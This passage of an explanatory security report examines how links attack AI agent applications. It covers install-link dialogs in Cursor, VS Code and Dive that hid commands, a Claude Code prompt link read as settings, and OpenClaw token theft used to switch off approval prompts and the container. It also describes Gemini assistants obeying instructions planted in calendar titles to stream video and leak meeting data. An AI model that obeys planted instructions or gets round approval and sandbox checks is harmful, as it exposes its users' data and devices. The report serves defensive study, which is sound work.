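The same difference weakens one proposed defense. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) includes a rule that tells a model to save something only when the user's own typed message asks for it, and to ignore such requests in documents, emails and web pages. This should help against the web page in Varonis' memory test, but a "Summarize with AI" link could still get past the rule because its request to remember the company is in the user's message. The rule would work on links only if the application tracked which words came from the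 link and told the model, even after the user had pressed Enter.

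## Links that install tools for the agent

An install link, unlike a prompt link, is a request to the agent's application to add an MCP server. If the server runs on the user's computer, the link also specifies which program the application should start. The language model is not involved in the installation, so an attacker does not need prompt injection. The user's main protection is a confirmation dialog that shows what the link will add.

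Between August 2025 and July 2026, researchers reported faults in these dialogs in Cursor, VS Code and Dive, an open-source desktop application for using language models with MCP servers. Some dialogs left out part of what the user was approving, one showed the wrong product, and Dive's dialog sometimes did not appear.

### From the link to a running program

Suppose a programmer wants her agent to read her work calendar, and the maker of a calendar server offers an "Add to Cursor" button. The button holds an install link. According to Cursor's *MCP 伺服器*, a Chinese edition of the company's guide to these links, the link contains a name for the server and a configuration that tells Cursor how to start it or connect to it. For a made-up server, the configuration could be:

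`{"command": "calendar-server", "args": ["--calendar", "work"]}`

The first field names the program to start, and the second lists its arguments. The link encodes this text in Base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Any computer can decode Base64 instantly because it is not encryption, but hardly anyone can read it by eye. A user who hovers over the button will see that the link leads to Cursor, but not which program it will start.

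Proofpoint's *CursorJack* (2026), a study by an email security company, traces what happens next:

1. The user clicks the link, and the browser asks whether to open Cursor.
2. Cursor decodes the configuration and opens a dialog with the server's name and its settings. The dialog warns that the server will run commands with the user's own privileges.
3. The user chooses Install.
4. Cursor adds the configuration to a settings file called `mcp.json`.
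5. Cursor runs the command, which in this example starts `calendar-server`. The agent can then use the server's tools.

Cursor runs the saved command again each time it starts, so one approval lasts until someone removes the entry.

VS Code saves the configuration first and starts the server later. According to Microsoft's documentation, a second dialog appears before a new server starts for the first time. It asks whether the user trusts the server and links to the full configuration. VS Code skips this dialog if the user starts the server directly from the settings file.

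### Installing a server means running a program

The configuration of a remote Model Context Protocol (MCP) server contains a web address instead of a command. A local server runs on the user's machine, and the MCP project's security guidance warns that a malicious one can run any command with the privileges of the application that started it.

The program does not have to be on the computer when the user clicks the link. Many configurations use a launcher such as `npx`, which can fetch a package from the internet and run it. Proofpoint points out that the command field accepts any valid command, so the command does not have to start an MCP server.

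Approving the installation is therefore much like opening a downloaded program. On a developer's computer, the installed tool may be able to read source code, passwords for cloud services and keys for logging in to other machines. An agent's permission mode may not help, because it governs the actions the model chooses, and here the application runs the command itself.

A remote server cannot run a program on the user's computer this way, but it can still mislead the agent. In tool poisoning, for example, a server hides instructions in its tool descriptions, which the model reads. Proofpoint considered this less powerful than running a command, but also less visible to security software.

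### A rule for the dialog

Older versions of VS Code added an MCP server as soon as the user clicked the install button, according to *Visual Studio Code And The MCP Installation Prompt*, a July 2025 post on Den Delimarsky's website. If the server was local, VS Code also ran its command immediately. Microsoft then added a dialog that displayed the command first.

*MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, July 22, 2025) proposed requiring a confirmation dialog in every application that offers one-click installation of local servers. The proposal is now final. Before running anything, the application must show the exact command "without truncation", including all its arguments, warn that the operation may be dangerous, and let the user approve or cancel.

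The Model Context Protocol guidance also recommends, but does not require, running servers in a sandbox with few privileges and highlighting risky commands, such as those that delete files or request administrator rights.

Delimarsky's proposal named VS Code and Cursor as applications that already asked for consent, but the dialogs in both turned out to hide part of what the user was approving.

### Commands that Cursor did not show in full

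Eleven days after the proposal, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54133* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described the first of these flaws. Cursor's dialog displayed the command from an install link but left out its arguments. For the calendar server, a user would have seen `calendar-server` but not which calendar it would open.

In that example the omission is harmless. But what many common programs do depends on their arguments, which can include other commands to run. A user could read the whole dialog and recognize the program without knowing what it would do. The attack took two clicks, one on the link and one to approve the installation. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3 by displaying the arguments.

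In July 2026, *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability*, by the AI security company Adversa AI, reported that a link could still hide some of the arguments from the user. The dialog showed them in a text box only one line high, so the end of any long arguments ran past the right edge. The researchers put a harmless instruction first, then enough blank space to push a second instruction out of sight. The dialog appeared to ask for permission to open the Windows calculator. After the user approved, Cursor also ran the hidden instruction, which in this test contacted an outside web address.

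OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, had a similar fault in its Mac app. Its dialog showed only the first 240 characters of a message from a link, but the app acted on the whole message, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26320*.

Cursor's box contained the complete command, so the company could argue that nothing was truncated. That argument would at most satisfy the wording of the MCP rule, because a user has no reason to look for more text in a box that appears to hold a short, complete command.

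Adversa AI also described a link that looked like a request to review a colleague's code. It contained an installation link, which Cursor did not check when it examined the outer link. The installation dialog still appeared, but it named the server as GitHub, and someone who had just agreed to review code on GitHub might well have expected a question about GitHub.

### Cursor's response to Adversa

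Cursor closed both of Adversa AI's reports as duplicates. It said another researcher had already submitted the disguised link, and it traced the hidden arguments to the "single-line text box," a cause it said it had been tracking since April 27, 2026. The researchers first saw the problem in version 3.4.20 on Windows 11, and it was still present in version 3.9.8 on July 15.

Cursor does not appear to have announced a fix since. Its install links were still in use in August, when a user complained on Cursor's forum that version 3.15.6 opened without displaying the server to be installed (Aditya_Kumar, 2026, *MCP Installation Deeplink broken*). A reply, apparently from an employee, said that version 3.15.12 corrected this. The thread does not mention Adversa's findings. The user, citing a diagnosis written by Claude, blamed a new settings screen that lacked the old installation dialog. If that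 is right, Cursor has changed this part of the program since Adversa tested version 3.9.8, so the test does not show how the current dialog handles a long command.

This should be easy to fix. Adversa AI suggested wrapping the text so that all of it is visible, marking long runs of blank space, or showing the command's length next to a button that reveals the rest. Claude Code already does something similar for long prompts.

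### The wrong product in the dialog

Cyata, a security startup, found that the Cursor flaw of November 2025 let an install link make Cursor display a trusted dialog for Playwright, a popular browser automation tool, and then run a different command. *Critical Flaw in Cursor MCP Installation* (Riley, 2025) attributes this to weak checks on the link, which let some of its contents change how Cursor presented the installation.

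According to the official description, reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025), the victim also did not see the correct warning, and the link could conceal the commands. The false dialog gave the user a reason to approve, because Playwright is a legitimate tool that many developers know, whereas a missing argument might make a cautious user wonder what the program would do.

Cursor patched the flaw within two days of its discovery, according to Riley. That quick response makes the company's delay over the text box harder to explain.

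### Five settings that VS Code saved without showing

VS Code's dialog showed the command and its arguments, as the new rule required, but an MCP configuration can contain more. Luz (2026), in *Envade*, found that the dialog showed five fields of a link's configuration while VS Code saved up to five more. The hidden fields included environment variables, a file of additional variables, the folder the program would run in, and headers for web requests.

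Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts. Developers use them for ordinary purposes such as finding faults or adjusting performance. Some variables, though, tell a program to load additional code before it does anything else. An attacker could therefore present a genuine server, with its real name and command, and add a hidden variable that made it run the attacker's code first:

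1. The user clicks an install link for a server they recognize.
2. The dialog displays the expected package, command and arguments, and the user presses Install.
3. VS Code saves the whole configuration, including the hidden variable.
4. When the server next starts, it loads the attacker's code before its own.

The configuration stayed in the user's project, so restarting the editor or the computer did not remove it. Luz calls this a one-click attack, but the user also had to press Install, and the server had to start. VS Code's trust prompt, which Luz's account does not include, might have given the user another chance to stop the attack.

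The hidden headers allowed a different attack involving remote servers. A header can carry account credentials, and an attacker could put their own in the link. The agent would then work in the attacker's account without the user noticing. The attacker could read any documents and questions the agent sent to the service, without stealing the user's password.

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-41613 Visual Studio Code Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) describes a narrower problem than Luz does. It classifies the flaw as session fixation, in which an attacker gets a victim to use a session the attacker has chosen. That category fits the headers better than the variables. In the advisory, the victim opens a malicious file, whereas Luz describes a link. The advisory says that the attacker could gain the permissions of the server's own account, but does not mention running code on the user's computer.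 Luz's description explains the fix better, because VS Code now displays the environment variables and the file of variables as well as the headers.

According to Luz, the fix covers those three fields but not the program's folder or the fifth hidden field, which holds development settings. Luz describes no attack that used either. Updating VS Code does not undo earlier installations, so Luz advises developers to check their saved configurations for variables, headers and folders they did not enter themselves.

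The MCP rule might not have prevented Envade. It requires applications to display "all arguments and parameters", which a developer could reasonably read as only the text on the command line. A stricter rule would require the application to save only the fields that its dialog displays.

### When Dive did not ask

In Dive, some links could install a server without showing a dialog. According to a copy of the developers' advisory, *One-click Remote Code Execution Through Deep Links for MCP Install*, the user interface asked for confirmation only if the link declared one particular connection type, but the installer accepted several types and could run a command under the others too. Whoever wrote the link could therefore avoid the dialog by declaring a different type.

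NVD's *CVE-2026-23523 Detail*, the US government's entry for the flaw, says only that Dive installed servers "without sufficient user confirmation". The developers made confirmation mandatory in version 0.13.0.

Dive had already fixed another flaw in its links in September 2025. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-58176*, a victim could trigger it by clicking a link on a legitimate website, or just by visiting a malicious page that opened the link automatically. In both flaws, Dive mishandled the connection type in the configuration. When the developers fixed the first one, they evidently did not check everything else that depended on that setting.

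### Versions and known attacks

The public records and reports give these versions:

| Flaw | Fault in the dialog | Affected versions | Fixed in | What the victim did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54133 | Left out the arguments | Up to 1.2 | 1.3 | Opened a link and approved |
| Dive, CVE-2025-58176 | Not described | 0.9.0 to 0.9.3 | 0.9.4 | Opened a link, or visited a page that did |
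| Cursor, CVE-2025-64106 | Displayed the wrong warning and hid commands | Up to 1.7.28 | 2.0 | Opened a link and approved |
| Dive, CVE-2026-23523 | Did not always appear | Up to 0.12.6 | 0.13.0 | Opened a link |
| VS Code, CVE-2026-41613 (Envade) | Left out five fields | Before 1.119.1 | 1.119.1 | Opened a link and approved; the server then started |
| Cursor, Adversa's report | Let long arguments run out of view | 3.4.20 and 3.9.8 tested | Apparently no announcement | Opened a link and approved |

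The record for the first flaw gives the earliest affected version as 1.17, probably a slip for 1.1.7.

None of these sources describes an attack on real users. MITRE's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) listed no exploitation of the false Playwright dialog, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-23523* (2026) listed only a demonstration for Dive, and Microsoft marked Envade as not exploited. But each assessment was made within about a day of the flaw's publication, so they are weak evidence of what attackers did afterward.

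### CursorJack: a dialog that showed the command

Proofpoint researchers tested what an attacker could do without hiding anything, using Cursor's installation process as designed. They tested Cursor as it was on January 19, 2026.

The researchers began with an email containing an ordinary web link, because Microsoft Outlook does not make `cursor` links clickable. The web link led to a page that redirected the browser to the install link. The victim then had to let the browser open Cursor and choose Install in the dialog. Cursor then ran a command that downloaded a script, which downloaded a program that gave the researchers remote control of the computer. This program ran separately from Cursor.

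The attack worked only if the victim trusted the email and accepted the installation, and the computer allowed Cursor to start other programs. Security software or a company's list of permitted programs could have stopped it. Proofpoint found no way to install a server silently in Cursor's default setup.

The dialog showed the settings and the warning about privileges, but the warning was the same whether the link came from Cursor's own directory of servers or from a stranger. The link's author could also give the server any name, such as "Azure DevOps", a Microsoft service, and Cursor did not check whether the link came from Microsoft.

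Proofpoint reported this to Cursor, which closed the report as out of scope. The researchers then published their test code.

### Is an approved installation a flaw?

Cursor's decisions suggest that it accepts a report only when the dialog shows the command incorrectly or incompletely, although the published accounts do not quote the company stating this rule. It fixed the two flaws of that kind and had already logged the one-line text box as a problem. It rejected the report in which the dialog worked as intended and the user approved the command anyway.

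There is a good case for this rule, because any application that lets people add software has to accept their approval at some point. Someone who ignores an accurate warning about an install link could also be talked into running a downloaded program or pasting a command into a terminal. Adversa AI, although highly critical of Cursor, concedes that install links make an attack only modestly more likely to succeed than these older methods. If persuading a user to approve an install counted as evidence of a flaw, Cursor could close the report only by removing install links.

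Even an accurate dialog may not give users enough information to judge whether an install is safe. If the dialog displays a launcher and the name of a package, with nothing hidden, the user knows exactly what Cursor will run. But its safety depends on the code inside the package, which the dialog does not display. The server's name does not help, because the link's author chose it. Luz credits Cursor with warning users that a configuration came from an external source, which VS Code did not do. But a warning that is the same every time does not help users identify unsafe links, because the configuration in a trustworthy company's install link also comes from an external source.

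Delimarsky acknowledged when proposing the rule that users might approve malicious commands despite the warnings and that attackers could make such commands look legitimate. Proofpoint argues that AI coding tools have made approval a habit even among experienced developers, though it did not measure this.

Official severity ratings reflect the same uncertainty about how much a user's approval should count. The original record rated Cursor's missing-arguments flaw 5.3 out of 10, or medium. The US standards agency NIST rated it 9.6, or critical, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2025-54133*.

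Cursor's rule is a reasonable way to sort bug reports but a poor test of whether install links are safe. A user who approves an unknown package has agreed to run it without learning whether it is trustworthy, however accurately the command is described.

### What else could limit an install link

Proofpoint wants servers to carry digital signatures from verified publishers, and dialogs to be stricter for links from unknown sources. Windows already labels files from the internet so that Office can restrict their macros. Doing the same for links would be harder because the receiving application rarely gets information about who wrote a link or which page it was on. A signature on the server avoids this problem because it identifies the publisher wherever the link appeared.

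Delimarsky expects less from signatures. He writes on den.dev that Windows has had them since the 1990s, and people still click through the warnings about unsigned programs. He expects the greatest benefit from sandboxes, which limit what a server can reach even after the user has made a mistake. VS Code can sandbox local servers on macOS and Linux, but not on Windows, and only if the sandbox is turned on in each server's configuration. VS Code then stops asking the user to approve each use of that server's tools, so the protection depends on how tightly the sandbox restricts files and network connections.

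Another approach is to limit what the link can contain. Links for Replit, an online coding service, can add only remote servers, so they have no field for a command to run on the user's computer. Replit also scans the traffic between its agent and the servers. According to Adversa AI, links to the code editor Windsurf name a server in a curated registry, which administrators can restrict. A stranger can still send such a link but cannot write the command that runs.

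A registry shifts the decision from the user to whoever reviews its entries, and reviewers can also miss things. On October 29, 2026, Cursor disclosed in its *Security notice* that its marketplace for editor extensions had carried an unofficial, malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. It affected up to 5,000 users, none of whom needed to open an install link.

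## Links that change the agent's settings or connections

A link can also take effect while an agent's application is still starting, before the user has approved anything and before the model has received any text. In 2026 researchers reported two such flaws. In Claude Code, a link could change the settings of a new session. In OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, a link could change which server the control page connected to. Either flaw could let an attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

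### A prompt that became a setting

When a user clicks a link to Claude Code, the URL handler starts the program with an option that fills the input box, followed by the prompt from the link. The security researcher Joernchen found that Claude Code could mistake the prompt for another option before it reached the box.

The mistake was in an early startup step that searches the command line for settings. According to the security company Aikido, this step looked for any argument that began with the name of the settings option, without properly distinguishing options from their values. If the prompt, which was a value, began with the right characters, Claude Code loaded it as settings.

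The imaginary picture viewer `picview` could fail in the same way. Suppose its developer adds an option for captions:

`picview --caption "--erase" lake.jpg`

If `picview` reads the line in order, it shows the picture with `--erase` as caption text, because `--erase` comes directly after `--caption`. But if it first searches the whole line for `--erase`, it will delete the picture.

This is argument injection, as in Trillian and Microsoft's LocalBridge, but the older fixes would not have been enough. Claude Code could misread the prompt even when it arrived as a single, correctly quoted argument. An end-of-options marker might not have helped either, because a search that ignores argument order could also ignore the marker.

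The flaw is more like the one in Dive, where the user interface and the installer had different rules for which install links needed confirmation. In Claude Code, the early search and the rest of the program interpreted the link's text differently. Checking the text in one place does little good if another part of the program reads it by different rules.

### How a setting can run a command

Claude Code's settings can include hooks, which are commands that the program runs automatically at certain moments. A team might use one to format the code after every edit. Other hooks run when a session starts.

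Joernchen demonstrated the attack on macOS with a link that added a hook of this second kind. Opening the link started Claude Code, which ran the command without the victim having to send the prompt. A browser might still have asked whether to open Claude Code, but the question would have looked the same for a harmless link.

According to Anthropic's *Deep links*, a link to Claude Code "never executes anything on its own" and only chooses a folder and fills the prompt box. This accurately describes the design, but Joernchen's attack still ran a command because Claude Code had already used the prompt text for something else. The attack did not require the model to receive the prompt early.

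An outsider can also supply settings in a file. Claude Code reads a settings file from the project folder, so a team can share one configuration, but a stranger's project can also include its own settings. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files*, published in February 2026, examined these files as a way to run commands and steal account credentials. This attack requires the victim to open the attacker's project in Claude Code, while Joernchen's needed only a link.

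### Fixed in April, published in May

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.118, and Aikido lists every version up to 2.1.117 as affected. A packaging file hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory dates the 2.1.118 build to April 22, 2026, and Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) also places the version in that week. Joernchen published the finding on May 12, almost three weeks after the build.

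Anthropic does not appear to have published a security notice for this flaw. Its summary of that week's releases presents custom color themes as the main addition in 2.1.118 and does not mention links, though most people wouldn't look for a security fix in a summary of new features. The security company Corgea's list of known flaws in the program, *@anthropic-ai/claude-code*, had 27 entries in July 2026, none of which described this flaw. Aikido labeled its own entry "Pre-CVE", meaning the flaw had no number in the public catalog at the time.

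Claude Code normally updates itself, so most users probably received the fix without needing to know about it. The lack of a catalog number matters more for people who update by hand and companies that hold back new versions, because they often decide which updates are urgent by checking lists like Corgea's. Microsoft's 2021 fix for `ms-officecmd` caused the same problem because it also lacked a catalog number.

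### CVE-2026-35020 and its local precondition

Another reported flaw, CVE-2026-35020, involved the code that opens a terminal window when a user clicks a link to Claude Code. An attacker could not exploit it with a link alone.

On Linux, Claude Code checks the `TERMINAL` environment variable to find the user's preferred terminal program. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-35020 Detail*, Claude Code put the variable's value into a shell command without neutralizing special characters, so anyone who controlled the variable could add their own commands. An attacker first needed a way to set variables on the victim's computer. The same code also ran during ordinary use, without any link.

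Phoenix Security reported the problem on March 31, 2026. According to its *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* (2026), Anthropic closed the report three days later as "Informative", arguing that control of an environment variable "implies existing code execution". Phoenix Security disagreed. VulnCheck, which issued the catalog number, initially rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10.

VulnCheck withdrew the CVE number on May 29. Arawa's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026), a copy of the catalog entry, gives a reason close to Anthropic's: an attacker who can set any environment variable already has access equivalent to running code. The decision means the original score is a poor guide to the danger of clicking a link, but it does not excuse how Claude Code built the command. Copies made before the withdrawal may still show the original score.

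### OpenClaw: a new server, and the token to go with it

OpenClaw, an assistant earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, spread quickly after its release in November 2025. Users connect it to their messaging accounts and often let it control their computers. A service called the gateway runs the assistant, usually on the user's machine, and the user manages it through a web page called the Control UI.

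To connect to the gateway, the control page needs its address and an access token. The page stored both in the browser. It also accepted a new gateway address from its own link, which led to the flaw known as CVE-2026-25253. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), by a company that sells automated code analysis, traces it through three parts of the program:

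1. One part read the gateway address from the link and saved it as a setting.
2. A second part connected to the saved address as soon as the page loaded.
3. A third part included the stored token in the first message to the gateway.

Each step is reasonable if the address belongs to the user's gateway. Together, the steps let anyone who could get the user to open a link choose where the token went. NVD's official record, *CVE-2026-25253 Detail*, also attributes the flaw to a connection made "without prompting".

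The attack worked on anyone who had logged in to the control page, according to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory. Visiting a malicious website was enough, because the site could open the link itself without the victim approving or typing anything. MITRE (2026) included the flaw in an investigation of OpenClaw and noted that the full attack took milliseconds.

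The stolen token gave its holder administrator control over the gateway. OpenClaw normally asks for the user's approval before it runs a dangerous command, and users can make it run commands inside a container, an isolated environment. These safeguards limit what the assistant can do if the model makes a bad choice. But the gateway's own interface could switch them off, so depthfirst's researcher did not need to find a weakness in either one. The researcher used the token to turn off the approval prompts, disable the container and run a command directly on the computer.

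Claude Code had recently had a similar problem with a file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) describes a project whose settings specified which server Claude Code contacted. If a user started Claude Code in the project's folder, it sent requests to the attacker's server before asking whether the user trusted the folder. These requests could include the user's API key, which gives access to a paid Anthropic account. In both programs, an outsider supplied an address and the program sent a secret there before the user could object.

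### Why running on one's own computer did not help

Most OpenClaw users ran the gateway on a loopback address (localhost), which only programs on the same computer can reach, so an outsider on the internet cannot connect to it directly. But the user's browser is also on that computer, and it runs code from the websites the user visits.

The control page ran in the user's browser, which made an outgoing connection to the attacker's server. The attacker could therefore steal the token without connecting to the user's computer, and restrictions on who may connect to the gateway did not prevent the theft.

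Using the token was harder. If the gateway was open to the internet, the attacker could log in from anywhere. If it was reachable only from the victim's computer, the attacker had to go through the victim's browser, which a second flaw made possible.

Browsers normally prevent a page on one website from reading another website's responses, a rule called the same-origin policy. OpenClaw's gateway used WebSockets, connections that stay open so that a page and a server can exchange messages at any time. Browsers do not apply the rule to WebSockets. They tell the server which website is asking to connect and let the server accept or refuse. The depthfirst researcher found that OpenClaw's gateway did not check which website was asking, so a page on the attacker's website could connect to it and present the stolen token. Any website could also contact Zoom's hidden web server in 2019.

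### The repair, and a second one in February

OpenClaw's maintainers rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. They fixed it in version 2026.1.29, released on January 30, 2026, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). depthfirst published its account two days later and mentioned that someone else had reported the same bug.

The control page now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting to it. This question is easier to answer than the one in an install dialog because few people have a reason to change their gateway because of a link. An unfamiliar address should therefore look wrong even to someone who knows nothing about software packages.

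Updating does not necessarily cancel a token that has already leaked, so the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) advised people to replace their tokens and other credentials if they had visited untrusted websites while using an affected version. It also suggested keeping the control page in a browser profile separate from everyday browsing. As of February 4, only five days after the fix, the university knew of no confirmed widespread attacks.

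The confirmation protected the token, but websites' access to the gateway still needed work. Miggo's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), a copy of a later advisory, describes further changes in version 2026.2.25, at the end of February. OpenClaw extended its check of the connecting website to more kinds of browser connection. It also began to limit failed login attempts from the user's own computer, which it had previously exempted, and stopped silently pairing some new browser connections. The maintainers said that an attacker could exploit the remaining weakness only under certain conditions, and that it did not by itself let strangers on the internet run commands.

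### How many people were exposed

Nobody has published a sound count of the people who could have fallen victim to the January flaw. The available figures come from companies that scan the internet for OpenClaw gateways:

- Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reports more than 21,000 on January 31, one day after the fix.
- Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted more than 30,000 between January 27 and February 8 for the security company Bitsight.
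- SecurityScorecard found 40,214 at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

These scans could detect only gateways that were open to the internet. OpenClaw's designers meant it to run locally, so the figures leave out most of the people the browser attack could reach. They also include some people who were safe because they had updated or had never logged in to the control page. The totals are more useful as a rough measure of how many gateways an attacker could have entered with only a stolen token.

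depthfirst put the number of developers using OpenClaw at more than 100,000. If that is roughly right, the number of vulnerable installations in late January was probably well above any of the three scans, but the company did not explain where its figure came from.

### A service in the editor that asked for no token

Claude Code had exposed a local service to websites a year before Joernchen's finding. Its VS Code extension starts a small MCP server on the user's computer so that the agent and the editor can work together. In versions before 1.0.24, that server accepted connections without authentication (CVE-2025-52882), according to exp10it's *Attack Surface Analysis of Claude Code*.

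The server used WebSockets, so any web page the user visited could try to connect. The page needed the server's port, the number that identifies a service on a computer. The extension picked this number at random, but a page could keep guessing. Once connected, the page could call the server's tools, which exp10it considers enough to run commands on the computer.

An attacker only needed the user to visit a page while the editor was running, and did not need a deep link or a stolen token. Later versions of the extension require anything that connects to supply a secret value, which a web page has no ordinary way to obtain.

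OpenClaw's control page gave away its token, so a secret alone would not have been enough. If the gateway had also checked which website was connecting, a page on the attacker's site could not have used the token through the browser. Gateways open to the internet would still have depended on the token staying secret, because an attacker's own program can fake which website it is connecting from.

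### What a more cautious model would have changed

The Claude Code link flaw, the OpenClaw flaw and the one in the editor extension were all mistakes in ordinary code, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented them. Claude Code ran the hook before the model had received a prompt. OpenClaw's control page sent the token while it was loading. The editor extension accepted calls directly from web pages, without involving a model. Developers could fix these mistakes with ordinary methods: reading options in order, asking before connecting to a new server, and checking who is on the other end of a connection.

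Testing how a model responds to malicious prompts would therefore not reveal such flaws. depthfirst's software found the flaw in OpenClaw by tracing the address from the link through the program to the token. McFeters and colleagues' 2008 tool for Windows had a similar purpose.

The agents made the consequences worse. A stranger who gained control of OpenClaw's gateway could read the owner's private messages and act through the owner's accounts. A cautious model would then be of limited help, because requests sent with the owner's token would appear to come from the owner.

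OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026), published in February, describes another OpenClaw flaw. A tool accepted almost any gateway address the assistant gave it, which could make OpenClaw connect to a server chosen by someone else. The address came from a tool call rather than a link, so the model might have supplied it on a stranger's instruction, but could also have refused if it recognized the instruction as suspicious. Restricting the addresses the tool accepts protects the user even when the model is fooled.

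## When the agent opens the link itself

In most of the attacks so far, a person followed a link and an application on their computer received it. Agents can also open links themselves. Many have a tool for visiting web addresses, and a coding agent with a terminal can run the same command a programmer would type to have the operating system open any link. In these cases, the model decides whether to open the link, and an outsider's text can influence that decision.

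### A click without a person

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's email, and one message comes from a stranger:

1. The agent's software sends the text of the messages to the model.
2. The model outputs a request to open a link. The address may come from the stranger's message, or the model may have composed it.
3. The software passes the link to the operating system, which starts the URL handler.

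The handler receives the same link whether a person or an agent opens it, and it has no reliable way to distinguish the two cases. But the user asked only for a summary and may not know that another application has started. The browser's prompt about opening another program may not appear either, because the agent can pass the link directly to the operating system.

An agent can also leak data through the address it opens. An attacker writes an ordinary link before the victim sees it, so the link cannot contain the victim's secrets. But a model can write a new address that includes something it has just read, such as the subject of an email. Opening that address sends the text to whoever runs the website.

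### From a calendar invitation to a video call

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated both problems on three assistants based on Google's Gemini models: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. They attacked only their own accounts. An attacker used the victim's email address to send a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions for the model.

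Gemini used a central model to plan the work and separate agents for the calendar, email, home devices and phone functions. Only the central model could start another agent, a restriction meant to limit what an outsider's text in one service could do elsewhere. But the central model still received each agent's output. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent returned the malicious title along with the others, and the central model followed the instructions in it. Gemini opened a link later in the conversation, after the user sent an ordinary reply such as "thanks."

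On Android, a link opened by the agent could start another app. In one test, Gemini opened Zoom, which joined the researchers' meeting and streamed video of the user. In others, it opened the browser, which revealed the phone's approximate location, started a download, or sent the researchers the titles of six meetings in a web address. Instructions in the subject of an email also worked.

The Zoom link was an ordinary `https` link to a meeting, so allowing only web links, as Nextcloud and Mumble now do, would not have stopped it.

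The victim had to ask about their calendar or email, but people do this so often that Nassi and colleagues placed the attack between zero clicks and one. A stranger's invitation appears automatically only if the calendar's settings allow it. The researchers thought most people probably keep the default setting, but did not measure this.

They rated each threat by combining its likely harm with how easy it was to carry out. These are the ratings for attacks that opened another app:

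| Result | Rating when tested | Estimate with defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| Theft of information from emails | Critical | Medium |
| A worm that emails itself to the victim's contacts (described, not tested) | Critical | Medium |
| Theft of meeting titles | Very high | Medium |
| The user's location | High | Low |
| An unwanted download | Medium | Very low |

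Nassi and colleagues rated 73 percent of the threats they analyzed as high or above, but in their list of ratings the share is 10 of 14, or 71 percent. The higher figure fits if the Zoom attack counts twice, once for the invitation and once for the email.

The last column is a forecast that assumes an assistant combines five defenses the researchers proposed, such as asking the user before acting on outside data and comparing what the assistant would do with and without that data. The researchers judged, but did not test, that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialized processors and months of preparation.

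Google received the report in February 2025 and asked for 90 days to respond. It extended its confirmation prompts to risky operations that involve a user's documents and mail, other apps or connected devices. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google reran the original attack prompts with many variations and reported that the defenses worked. Its statement called the techniques "theoretical," although the researchers had recorded videos of the attacks on Google's own products.

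### A sign-in address that ran a command

An agent's software sometimes opens a link without the model choosing to. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* explains that when a remote MCP server requires an account, the application has to open the server's sign-in page in a browser. The server supplies the page's address.

In OpenCode, an AI coding agent, a malicious server could use this address to run commands on a developer's computer. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026), OpenCode passed the address to a helper that placed it in a PowerShell command without neutralizing special characters. PowerShell could then run part of the address as a command.

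The flaw affected Windows and the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows. On macOS and Linux, OpenCode opened the browser without using a command shell. The attack also required the developer to add the malicious server and start the sign-in, not just open a session. But an attacker could have taken over a server that was trustworthy when the developer added it.

The attack used an ordinary `https` address, so checking that the address began with `https` would not have stopped it. OpenCode added that check anyway, but fixed the vulnerability by updating the helper, a widely used package called `open`. Someone had reported the package's behavior on Windows as a risk in 2023. The maintainers fixed this in version 11, but OpenCode was still using an older release.

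Pillar Security reported the flaw on August 29, 2026. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed it on September 28 in version 1.18.33. Versions 1.0.137 through 1.18.32 are vulnerable. Anomaly presented the fix as a routine change and did not publish an advisory or request a CVE number, so security scanners do not flag the old versions. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reported Pillar's concern that users were unaware of the risk.

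Anomaly's security policy describes user-configured MCP servers as "outside our trust boundary." That is reasonable for a local server, which can already run any command on the computer, but less convincing for a remote one, because a developer who connects to an online service has not agreed to let it run programs on their machine. Still, Pillar's proposed severity score of 9.8 out of 10 seems high for an attack that requires the developer to sign in.

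Other companies had this problem before Anomaly. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) describes how malicious servers could take control of a user's computer through sign-in flaws in tools such as Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The program mcp-remote had an almost identical flaw in 2025, which did receive a CVE number.

### AutoJack: a web page reaches a local service

Opening an ordinary web page can be dangerous even if no other application starts. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated this in June with AutoGen Studio, a tool from its research division for building and testing agents. Microsoft called the attack AutoJack.

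The researchers built a simple agent that summarizes web pages and ran it on the same computer as AutoGen Studio. When they gave it the address of a malicious page, the attack took four steps:

1. The agent opened the page in its own browser, which ran the page's code.
2. The code connected to a local service that AutoGen Studio used for MCP servers.
3. The service accepted the connection without a login. AutoGen Studio's main login check skipped this service because it was supposed to do its own check, but nobody had added one.
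4. The request contained a command, supposedly for starting an MCP server. AutoGen Studio ran it with the developer's privileges, without checking which program it would start.

In the test, the command only opened the Windows calculator.
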